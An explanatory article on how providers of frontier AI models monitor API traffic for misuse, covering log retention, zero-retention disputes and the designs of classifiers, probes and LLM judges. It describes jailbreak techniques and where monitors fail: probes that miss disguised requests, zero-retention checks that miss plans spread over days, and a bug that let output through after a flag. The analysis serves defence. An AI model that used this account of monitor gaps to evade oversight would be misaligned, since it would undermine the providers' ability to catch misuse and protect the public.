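# Misuse monitoring of frontier AI models served through an API, and what follows a flag

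## What usage monitoring is and who takes part in it

In usage monitoring, a company that serves an artificial intelligence (AI) model examines how people use the model, in order to find and stop those who use it to do harm. Monitoring matters most for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, such as the latest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Businesses usually reach these models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the AI company's computers and get an answer back.

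The provider is the company that serves the model, either the model's developer or a cloud company that resells it. The customer is the person or organisation that holds the API account. The end user is the person who types into the customer's product, and the provider often doesn't know who that is. Customers agree by contract to follow the provider's usage policy, which lists forbidden uses, and the provider monitors usage to detect violations.

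### The path of one request

Suppose a travel company has built a chat assistant on a frontier model. An end user types a question. The company's server adds instructions for the model and the key that identifies the company's account, then sends everything to the provider. The provider checks the key, runs the model on the text and returns an answer, which the company shows to the end user.

The end user sees only the question and the answer. The travel company sees the full exchange and usually knows who the person is from a login or a payment. The provider sees the text in both directions, the travel company's account, and details such as the time and size of each request. It does not see who the end user is, so ten thousand travellers appear as one busy account.

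Customers can narrow that gap. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that they attach to each request a "safety identifier", a string that stands for one end user. The customer makes it by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a code that does not reveal the original. OpenAI can then tell when many suspicious requests come from the same person without learning the person's name. The identifier is optional, as is the equivalent in Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*. That document also advises customers to store an ID with every call so that they can find an offending exchange in their own systems. Some customers reach the model through a gateway, a service that routes requests to several providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes one that passes such identifiers along.

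Many customers buy access through a cloud company, and who handles their data depends on who runs the model. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself on Azure, its cloud platform. It commits not to make prompts and answers available to OpenAI, and its own authorised employees do any human review. When Azure customers use Claude, however, Anthropic runs the model and processes the data, while Microsoft provides the sign-in, access controls and usage tracking. InfoQ (2026) reports that European system architects repeatedly encounter this difference when they seek approval for a model inside their companies.

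Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, the developers cannot access the accounts where their models run. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) describes an exception that began in June 2026. Customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock had to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic and allow human review. AWS has since withdrawn that arrangement. Under AWS's *Data retention*, content for the Fable models stays with AWS, which carries out the human review that Anthropic requires as a condition of access. Because the terms changed while the model and the cloud stayed the same, customers who want to know who may read their prompts have to check the current terms.

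### Why the maker of a released model cannot watch it

A provider can monitor an API because every request passes through its computers. Most commercial AI systems process requests unencrypted, as de Mello Barreto (2025) notes in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. The provider can therefore read a request, and it can also decline to answer it or stop accepting the account's key.

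None of this holds once the weights have left the developer's control. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Requests then stay on the user's own machine. The developer has no log to read and no account to close, and it cannot recall the copy. The new holder can also leave out the safety stack, the filters and monitors that a provider runs around a model. De Mello Barreto expects that providers wishing to avoid monitoring could move to models on users' devices, or to homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data while it stays encrypted. In both cases the provider would be unable to read the exchange.

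Whoever operates the computers that run a model is the one able to monitor its use. On Bedrock, that is AWS, not the developer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the models whose traffic AWS keeps for misuse checks. The list includes OpenAI's models except its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. AWS gives no reason for the exemption, but someone who wanted to misuse gpt-oss unobserved could run it without Amazon. When a government runs a copy of a model on a classified network with no link to the provider, the government is the one able to monitor its use.

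### Refusal training, the usage policy and monitoring

Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but these refusals sometimes fail, which leaves monitors with much more to do. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* starts from the fact that users can jailbreak current language models, meaning that they can word a prompt so that the model does what it was trained to refuse. The post discusses how a company could manage catastrophic misuse even if reliable refusal remains an unsolved technical problem.

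Refusal is also a weak defense because a refused user loses almost nothing and can try again. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. The attack may succeed even if the model correctly refuses nearly all of them. A monitor that analyzes the attempts together can detect the pattern, and the provider can then cut off the attacker's access. De Mello Barreto's main argument for monitoring is that it lets a developer respond to the first cases of misuse by limiting what the same person can do next. He concedes that a banned user can switch to another company's model.

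The usage policy gives the provider the authority to act. Anthropic warns API customers that it may suspend or end their access over breaches, and AWS holds customers responsible for what their end users submit as well as for their own input. Without monitoring, a policy works only on people who intend to obey it. The policy in turn defines what monitoring looks for. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a single system in which the same team writes the policy, influences the model's training and enforces the rules in use.

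### What providers watch for

Usage policies forbid many things, including harassment and hate speech, but most of the effort in monitoring and responding to flags goes to a few kinds of misuse.

Cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons could cause harm on an especially large scale. OpenAI's *Safety checks* names risky biology and chemistry as the activity for which OpenAI may currently block an end user's identifier. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a September 2026 announcement, Anthropic lists attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities among the signals it monitors for, along with signs of stolen credentials. An intruder who uses a bank's stolen API key makes the bank's account appear responsible for the misuse.

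Fraud is a more ordinary misuse and was an early concern. *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, a 2021 conference poster by Javadi, Norval and colleagues, cites criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and demanded a transfer of €220,000. In influence operations, governments or other groups use a model to produce propaganda under false identities. De Mello Barreto mentions an Iranian government disinformation operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024. Providers also look for child sexual abuse material in both user uploads and model outputs.

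Planned violence differs from these because the model's answer may be harmless, and the concern is what the user has revealed, such as an intention to attack a named person. Misuse can also harm the provider itself, as when a competitor sends a model huge numbers of prompts and uses the answers to build a copy.

### The basic terms

A monitor is any automated system that scores usage for misuse. A flag is the signal a monitor gives when the score passes a set threshold, and harmless use sometimes triggers one. Many monitors are classifiers, models that assign a text to a category such as harmful or harmless. In June 2026, AWS described its own as algorithms that assign a type of harm and a level of confidence.

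Three rates describe how well a monitor works:

- Recall = harmful cases flagged ÷ all harmful cases
- False-positive rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases
- Precision = harmful cases flagged ÷ all cases flagged

Suppose 100,000 passengers walk through an airport metal detector and 10 of them carry a knife. The detector beeps for 9 of those 10, so its recall is 90 per cent. It also beeps for 1 per cent of the other passengers, about 1,000 people, because of belts and keys. That 1 per cent is its false-positive rate. The guards therefore stop about 1,009 passengers to find 9 knives, so the precision is a little under 1 per cent.

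The detector in this example has low precision because knives are rare, not because it works badly. A more sensitive setting might catch the tenth knife, but it would also stop many more people with belts. A provider's flags also have low precision whenever harmful requests make up a tiny share of its traffic, so a flag on its own proves little.

Monitoring can happen in real time or after the fact. Real-time monitoring checks a request while the model is producing its answer. OpenAI, for example, may hold back an answer that would normally stream piece by piece while it runs extra checks on a user it suspects. If a check fails, the user sees none of the answer. After-the-fact monitoring checks stored logs, so the provider can close the account, but the user already has the answer. Companies often call this second kind "offline". AWS does, and so does Anthropic's 2025 report on the protections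 it calls ASL-3, which lists "real-time classifier guards" and "offline monitoring" separately. Because it runs later, offline monitoring can compare requests made days apart.

### Early work on "AI as a Service"

The idea of monitoring usage is older than today's chatbots. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) is about cloud companies that rented out ready-made models for tasks such as translation and face recognition. Customers could get these models in a few clicks, with hardly any contact with the company, which had little idea what they went on to build.

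Javadi and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, saw that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had the beginnings of a monitoring system, because they charged by use and so had to count and record requests. The researchers proposed running "misuse indicators" over such records. A very high rate of face-detection requests, or large numbers of faces in each image, might point to surveillance of a population. Repeated searches for one face across many unrelated pictures could mean that a customer was tracking somebody. For risks that nobody had foreseen, they suggested comparing a customer's behaviour with its own past and with that of other customers. An indicator would often only suggest possible misuse, but they still thought this was better than "running blind".

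Their 2021 poster further sorted the indicators by whether they use metadata or content and whether they examine one customer or compare many. It also reported that clustering, a statistical method for grouping similar records, showed promise for estimating how many different faces a customer had processed.

Some parts of their method carry over to language models better than others. The purpose of a face-recognition request is clear, so counting requests can be informative. Requests to a general-purpose language model for help with a school chemistry lesson and with a nerve agent may look the same in billing records, and a provider usually has to read the text to tell them apart. Having to read the text makes the legal difficulties they raised more pressing. Under European data-protection law, a provider might need explicit consent from the people whose sensitive data it examines, but it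 could not find out who those people were without examining the data. They also worried about liability, because a company that discovers illegal activity may then have a duty to act on it, and so might prefer to "play dumb".

Providers monitored usage anyway. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an early, undated statement, describes thresholds that trigger automated action and a queue of cases for human reviewers.

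### From log to report

Misuse monitoring has five steps: logging, detection, review, action and reporting. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the policy page for its Gemini API, covers the first four. Google logs prompts, answers and accompanying context for a limited period. Automated systems scan usage for policy violations. Authorised employees may then review what the systems have flagged and confirm or correct the result. If they find a breach, Google may email the customer, limit or suspend its access or, as a last resort, close the account. Customers can appeal a suspension or closure.

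Other companies divide the work differently. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists a step between investigation and the ban, in which the company tries to identify the culprit, and another after the ban, in which it improves its defences. The order can also vary, since a real-time check can block an answer before anyone has looked at it.

The provider does not have to carry out every step. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic plans to roll out in phases from late 2026, eligible customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems search the logs, and the customer's staff review the flags. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been testing a comparable design, in which it receives a narrow safety signal but not the prompts behind it.

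The companies involved report few cases to anyone outside. AWS may report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, and US law requires online services to report this material once they detect it. For most other misuse, de Mello Barreto found in March 2025 that US law gave AI providers ways to pass critical threat information to the authorities but did not clearly require them to do so.

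## What providers log and who can read it

Logging is the first of the five steps and limits the other four, because a monitor can score only the data that reaches it and a reviewer can read only the data someone has kept.

The text of each exchange is the most informative record. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs", which may hold prompts and answers as well as data derived from them, such as classifier results. The text usually covers tool use too, because the model writes each tool call, such as a database search, into its answer, and the customer's software runs it and sends the result back in the next prompt. Some activity still stays outside the provider's records. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the customer's systems, not Anthropic's, store the screenshots and files from the tool that lets Claude operate a computer.

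The provider also has records about the account. OpenAI lists account information, billing information, usage statistics and support requests as "system data". The provider can also see when each request arrives and from which network address. In the travel company's case, the address belongs to the company's server, so it reveals nothing about the traveller. Anthropic enforces this use of a server for customers with zero data retention by rejecting any request that comes straight from a browser. Such records cannot show what anyone asked for, but they may show that an account has begun to send traffic at odd hours or from a new country, which can point to a stolen key.

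### Telling end users apart

OpenAI's safety identifier, the hashed code for one end user, is only as reliable as the customer's sign-up process. OpenAI does not carry the code over between its APIs or sessions, so the customer has to send the same value every time. OpenAI also asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, since a new account would normally have a new code.

Anthropic has a fuller version called a user profile, which is a record of a person or company the customer serves. The customer can attach the profile's ID to each request. Anthropic distinguishes between profiles for individual end users and those for companies to which the customer resells Claude. The profiles contain no prompts or answers, and Anthropic keeps them until the customer deletes them.

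Customers have a practical reason to send an identifier for each end user. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, hashes the identifiers it receives before sending them to the provider. Requests without one share a single identity for the whole account, so if one end user triggers a block, everyone else on the account may lose access too.

### The rules compared

Providers differ in how much they keep. For the Gemini API, Google keeps all prompts and answers for 55 days, nearly twice as long as OpenAI does. On Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses, Google has logged only prompts that its classifiers found suspicious. On Azure, Microsoft first has AI models check flagged content, and its abuse monitoring system stores nothing from that check. Anthropic has special rules for its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos families, which its *Covered Models* lists.

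The default rules, with the date of each provider's wording, compare as follows:

| Service and date | What the provider stores | For how long | Whether staff may read it | Who can opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, November 2026 | Prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days, or longer for legal reasons or to prevent harm | Yes, unless the customer has an arrangement that excludes it | Customers whom OpenAI approves |
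| Anthropic API, November 2026 | Prompts and answers for Covered Models; for other models, no conversation content "by default" | At least 30 days for Covered Models; up to 2 years for flagged sessions | Only by a controlled route, for example after a flag | Customers whom Anthropic approves, with tighter limits for Covered Models |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI, July 2025 | Content that may need human review | The abuse monitoring rules give no period | Yes, from secured workstations and with a manager's approval | Customers approved for modified abuse monitoring |
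| Google Gemini API, February 2026 | Prompts, context and answers | 55 days | Yes, after a flag | The monitoring rules offer no opt-out; Google covers zero retention separately |
| Google Vertex AI, August 2025 | Prompts that classifiers find suspicious | Up to 30 days | Yes, after a flag | Customers who apply successfully; those on invoiced billing were exempt |
| AWS Bedrock, June 2026 | Depends on the model | Up to 30 days for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | AWS staff may review Fable content under later terms | Any customer, at the cost of losing models that require retention |

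Anthropic's default retention policy is less clear than it appears in the table. The company says it does not retain conversation content by default except for Covered Models, but its settings page labels 30-day retention "standard". Customers who need certainty about an older Claude model have to check their contracts.

OpenAI offers approved customers two alternatives to ordinary logging. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their prompts and answers out of the abuse logs. Zero Data Retention does the same and also stops some features from saving conversations for later use. In both cases, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies.

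OpenAI lets customers choose the region where it stores their content, but some regions, including Japan and Australia, are open only to customers with one of these two arrangements. Customers who store their data in those regions therefore leave almost no text in the abuse logs.

### How a prompt reaches a human reader on Azure

Prompts on Azure go through several automated stages before a Microsoft employee might read them. Classifiers first look for harmful content in prompts and answers and rate its severity. Another system scores the customer's pattern of use, with higher scores when harmful content is frequent or severe, or when behaviour such as repeated jailbreak attempts suggests intent. Flagged material may then go to a language model, which checks the earlier result.

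An authorised employee may review the data if this automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low. The employee must use a Secure Access Workstation, a computer set aside for sensitive tasks, and get a team manager's approval through a "just-in-time" request instead of having standing access to the data. Reviewers for Azure resources in the European Economic Area are also located there. The wording on human access had not changed by April 2026.

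Some customers have material that they don't want Microsoft to store or read, or that they aren't allowed to share with it. They can apply for modified abuse monitoring if they are managed customers, meaning they have a Microsoft account team, and meet extra conditions. If Microsoft approves the application, human review stops, but automated detection continues and Microsoft still emails the customer about suspected abuse.

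Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review, but gives no figure. Accuracy probably drops most in the hardest cases, because employees mainly see what the automated review could not settle. A wrong flag may also take longer to correct, so Microsoft advises customers without human review to be ready to answer its notices to avoid an interruption.

Preview features can have different rules. Under its terms for generative AI previews, Microsoft may store inputs and outputs to monitor for abuse, and authorised employees may review flagged data unless a product's own terms provide otherwise.

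### Vertex AI and invoiced billing

In August 2025, Google exempted Vertex AI customers with invoiced billing accounts from prompt logging. These customers, typically larger businesses, did not have to apply. Other customers could request an exemption by filling in a form.

It is unclear whether the 2025 exemption for companies on invoiced billing covers the newest models. Google has since renamed the service Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and written separate rules for "Advanced AI", which includes Anthropic models. In those rules, Google Cloud warns that customers may be unable to opt out of logging for some features and tells them to ask their account team.

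The retention period is also uncertain. Google's 2025 rules set a limit of 30 days, but IntuitionLabs puts it at up to 90 days in a September 2026 guide for life-science companies. Customers should confirm the 90-day figure with Google before relying on it.

Google stores the logs in the customer's chosen region but does not encrypt them with customer-managed keys, so customers cannot make the logs unreadable by withdrawing a key. Customers who want zero retention must also do more than opt out of abuse logging. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes the specific steps they must take in several areas, and IntuitionLabs counts eight of them. Google covers the Gemini API on a separate page, *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*.

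### When one company's model runs on another's cloud

Different companies can control the same model even within one cloud. AWS sells Claude through Bedrock, where AWS processes the data, but customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic processes it. Google Cloud has one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. A customer therefore cannot tell from the cloud's name whose staff might read a flagged prompt.

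Under Google's rules for Advanced AI, both Google and the companies that developed the models run automated tools on the logged data, but only Google's employees may assess flagged prompts. A developer's classifier may therefore examine an exchange that none of the developer's staff can read.

In early June 2026, AWS was more restrictive on Bedrock. It wrote that it did not store prompts or answers, and that it might share only "classifier metrics" with model developers. A developer might learn from these metrics that many requests concerned violence, for instance, without seeing any of the requests.

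Within days, AWS introduced the sharing requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic told customers that retained data on Bedrock would stay in AWS, and the two companies' statements conflicted until AWS withdrew the requirement.

### The dispute over zero data retention

Zero data retention protects confidentiality by removing the record that after-the-fact monitoring needs. Many companies must follow strict rules about who may see certain information, and Anthropic heard from customers that hold privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. When another company starts storing such data, customers may also have to notify their own clients and amend contracts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that storage by the provider is awkward to approve under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the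 European Union's privacy law.

The argument for keeping records is that some misuse looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* relays an example given to Axios, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask either question. A monitor can't connect the two conversations if the first has been discarded, and stored classifier scores would not help much if both were low.

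Anthropic acted on this argument on 9 June 2026, when it began to require 30-day retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements for traffic to those models, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out. Customers could keep zero retention for older Claude models. Channel Insider quotes a risk report in which Anthropic had predicted that retention would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

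Anthropic first responded to the confidentiality objection by restricting access to the retained conversations. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in limited circumstances, such as after a flag, and each access leaves an entry in a log they cannot alter. This reduces the chance of casual or secret reading, but it does not help a law firm or bank whose obligations forbid an outside company from holding the material.

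Many customers were not satisfied. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the policy led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their internal use of the models. OpenAI, by contrast, promised on 19 August to keep offering zero data retention (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). It also previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. The customer holds either the stored text or the keys to it. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full details and can choose to share the text in an appeal.

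Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards about two weeks later. The retention rule was still the default in November for all six Covered Models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, although Willing's headline gives the impression that the announcement ended it. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications. It describes this exception as temporary and may withdraw it, including in response to misuse.

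OpenAI's promise also has limits. By November it had reserved the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after notifying them in writing. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs that its staff cannot review unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it may instead keep the content its classifiers flag and have people read it. For customers who would otherwise qualify for zero retention, Anthropic stores content from its strongest models by default and OpenAI does not, though both make exceptions.

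Both new systems address the confidentiality objection by separating the automated search of logs from permission to read them. As a result, the customer has to do more of the work and be trusted more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that regulated firms will have to staff the alert queue themselves. They also pay their cloud company for the storage. The arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch an intruder with a stolen key, because the provider also wants the intruder caught. It is weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the people who receive the full alert may not want to investigate.

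The Next Web observed in August that nobody outside OpenAI could test the company's claim that its system finds patterns without staff reading the exchanges. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper and now offers the system to customers who set up their own storage.

### What still runs when nothing is stored

Checks made during the exchange still run under zero retention. Anthropic's real-time classifiers, usage policy and enforcement systems apply to all traffic, including traffic from customers with the temporary exemption. OpenAI's older zero-retention safeguards examine each exchange separately, so they can stop an openly dangerous request but can miss a plan spread over several days. The providers still have billing and usage records.

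Providers can keep some customer content even under a zero-retention agreement. If Anthropic's systems flag a session, the company may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspect images for manual review, whatever the customer's retention arrangement.

Ordinary API features can also store data from zero-retention customers. Anthropic's batch service, which processes many requests together, stores data for 29 days, and its file service keeps files until the customer deletes them or they expire. Anthropic does not block zero-retention customers from using either service, so an engineer who uses batch processing for a large job can cause the company's prompts to be stored on Anthropic's servers without any warning from the API.

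## Classifiers that check each exchange

Real-time classifiers work even when a provider stores nothing. They run on every request, so they have to be fast and cheap to run. They also have to avoid misclassifying harmless exchanges as misuse, which is hard because nearly all exchanges are harmless, so even a tiny error rate affects many people.

### From a written policy to a stopped answer

A classifier starts as a set of written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic turned such rules, which it calls a "constitution", into a working system. The paper's constitution for chemical weapons lists harmful categories, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. The harmless categories show the classifier where the boundary lies, which reduces false refusals.

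Language models then write most of the training examples. Anthropic generated requests in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers, using a model it had trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The researchers varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. Contractors supplied further harmless text. When a new danger appears, the company can add a category and generate examples without waiting for real cases of misuse.

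Anthropic trained two language models as classifiers on this material. The input classifier scores the prompt, and the output classifier scores the answer as it streams, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each score estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, given the text so far. Once a score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

The provider chooses the threshold for flagging an exchange. To compare classifiers fairly, Anthropic's researchers set each one to flag the same share of an everyday sample, usually 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then count how many attacks each one misses.

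The software around a classifier needs testing too. One tester seemed to have beaten Anthropic's early system completely, but Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

### A language model as judge

The simplest design uses an ordinary language model with no special training. The provider gives the model the user's text and a written instruction, and the model replies with whether the text breaks the policy. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested three Gemini models in this role in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, to catch requests for help with cyber attacks. They checked prompts but not answers.

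Their test had to separate attacks from legitimate work that resembles them. Cybersecurity experts labelled short attack requests and "hard negatives", harmless questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how a well-known breach happened. The researchers added ordinary coding requests, multi-turn conversations, and attack requests that another model had disguised.

Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 91.4 per cent of the short attack requests. It wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of the ordinary coding requests and 14.1 per cent of the harmless security questions. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 6.7 per cent of the harmless security questions, but it also missed more of the short attacks, flagging 84 per cent. The researchers tried eight other instructions and saw no significant improvement.

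The main drawback is cost. A judge as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of serving each exchange. Providers can avoid this by training a smaller model for the task or running the judge only on exchanges that already look suspicious.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are smaller models trained to check each exchange. The company tested the first ones in two ways and published the results in early 2025. In the first test, it invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. Developers worry more about such methods than about a single lapse because someone without expertise would need reliable help at many steps to make a weapon.

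The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No tester got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. However, the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version to block chemical-weapons information and ran an automated test using jailbreak attempts kept out of its training. The model refused over 95 per cent of them with the classifiers and 14 per cent without. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and 23.7 per cent to the computing needed for each answer. That refusal rate is tolerable, but the long human test used the earlier version.

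A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor, an "exchange classifier" that scores the answer together with the prompt, because an answer can look harmless alone but be harmful when read next to the question. In a new round of attacks, testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one method produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half as many per attempt.

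The exchange classifier cost 50 per cent more to run than the older design. To reduce the cost, the researchers put a classifier about one-third the size in front of it. The smaller classifier scores all traffic and sends about 10 per cent of it to the exchange classifier. A flag from the smaller classifier leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the researchers could set its threshold low enough to flag nearly all known attacks.

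Combined with newer models and faster software, this arrangement cost less than a fifth as much as the single exchange classifier, and testers found vulnerabilities at almost the same rate. The small classifier, which still scored every exchange, now accounted for about 77 per cent of the cost.

### Probes that read the model's activations

A probe can score every exchange with much less computation than a separate classifier. While a language model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. A separate classifier has to process the same text again from the beginning, but a probe is a small formula that computes a score from the activations the model has already produced.

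The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. In the formulas below, a is the list of activations at one token, w the list of weights and b a constant:

- Raw score at token t: z(t) = w · a(t) + b
- Smoothed score: s(t) = the average of z over the latest 16 tokens
- Importance of token t in training: exp(s(t)) ÷ the sum of exp(s) over all tokens

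The smoothing prevents one odd word from stopping an answer. The third formula solves a problem with the training labels, which apply to whole exchanges although the probe must score every token. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one may become dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for that shared paragraph towards "50 per cent harmful". With the weighting, low-scoring tokens hardly count, so the probe can give the paragraph a low score and raise it only when the harmful part arrives.

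The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. But a probe depends on the inner workings of one model, so the provider has to train a new one for each model it serves.

Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by human testers. About 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A weighted average of the two scores let fewer attacks through than either alone.

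Anthropic's final system uses the probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the Haiku classifier. For those exchanges, the probe contributes 55 per cent of the final score and the classifier 45 per cent. The four systems compare as follows:

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Testers' attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
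|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the best-supported result. The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is weak because testers found so few vulnerabilities. They found one in 198,000 attempts, and at the rate for the system with two classifiers, they would have found between one and two. The results are also hard to compare because the systems protected different Claude models and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

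Most of the drop in refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report did not come from their new design. Their final system refused 0.05 per cent of requests in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that simple probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on very long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost 22 times as much, so they changed the probe's formula instead. The probe they chose takes an average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest, so that the rest of a long prompt doesn't drown out a short harmful passage.

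| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Recall on short attack requests | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Recall on attacks in longer conversations | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Recall on disguised attack requests | 79.4% | 57.5% |

The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as the judge and does equally well on plain requests, but it misses far more of the disguised ones. The researchers also tried accepting the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. Google has since put probes for cyber misuse into production.

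*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) adds some independent support. In preliminary tests on an open Google model, probes outperformed both much larger judge models and smaller models built for safety checks.

### OpenAI's staged monitors for biology and cyber

OpenAI also uses a check that takes little compute followed by one that takes more, but its first check looks for a topic. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes two tiers. In the first, fast classifiers determine whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Content that any of them flags goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to match an answer to a list of threats. The system blocks answers that fall into a high-risk category.

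A topic filter should miss little, because a topic is easier to recognise than an intention. But it also sends a lot of legitimate work to the second tier. A microbiology student's homework, for example, would go to the safety reasoner, which would then have to distinguish it from a weapons project.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds probes, which it calls activation classifiers. It first deployed them with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. When the activations suggest that harmful text is about to appear, the system pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise the stream resumes, so a false alarm delays the answer only briefly.

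The monitors also block some help that the model itself might give. This includes troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus and, for users outside the trusted access programme, large-scale searches for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model, released in March 2026, as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" cyber capability. Astra is the first at the next level, "Critical".

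OpenAI tests the monitors on deliberately difficult cases, including borderline conversations from real traffic, cases from its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it has not yet seen in use. For Astra, OpenAI reports that the reasoning monitor has "comparable performance to GPT-5.5". For an earlier product, *ChatGPT Agent*, by ailabwatch, cites a figure of 84 per cent for the monitor on one test set. Recall on a hand-picked set may differ a good deal from recall on real misuse, since a provider can only include the kinds of misuse it knows about.

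SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. The system refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. The figures count evasive answers as well as blocks, so they measure the model and its monitors together.

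### Why one check is not enough

All of these companies combine checks because misuse is rare. Suppose a provider serves 100 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier with 95 per cent recall flags 950 of the harmful ones. If its false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent, it also flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so under 1 per cent of the exchanges it flags are harmful.

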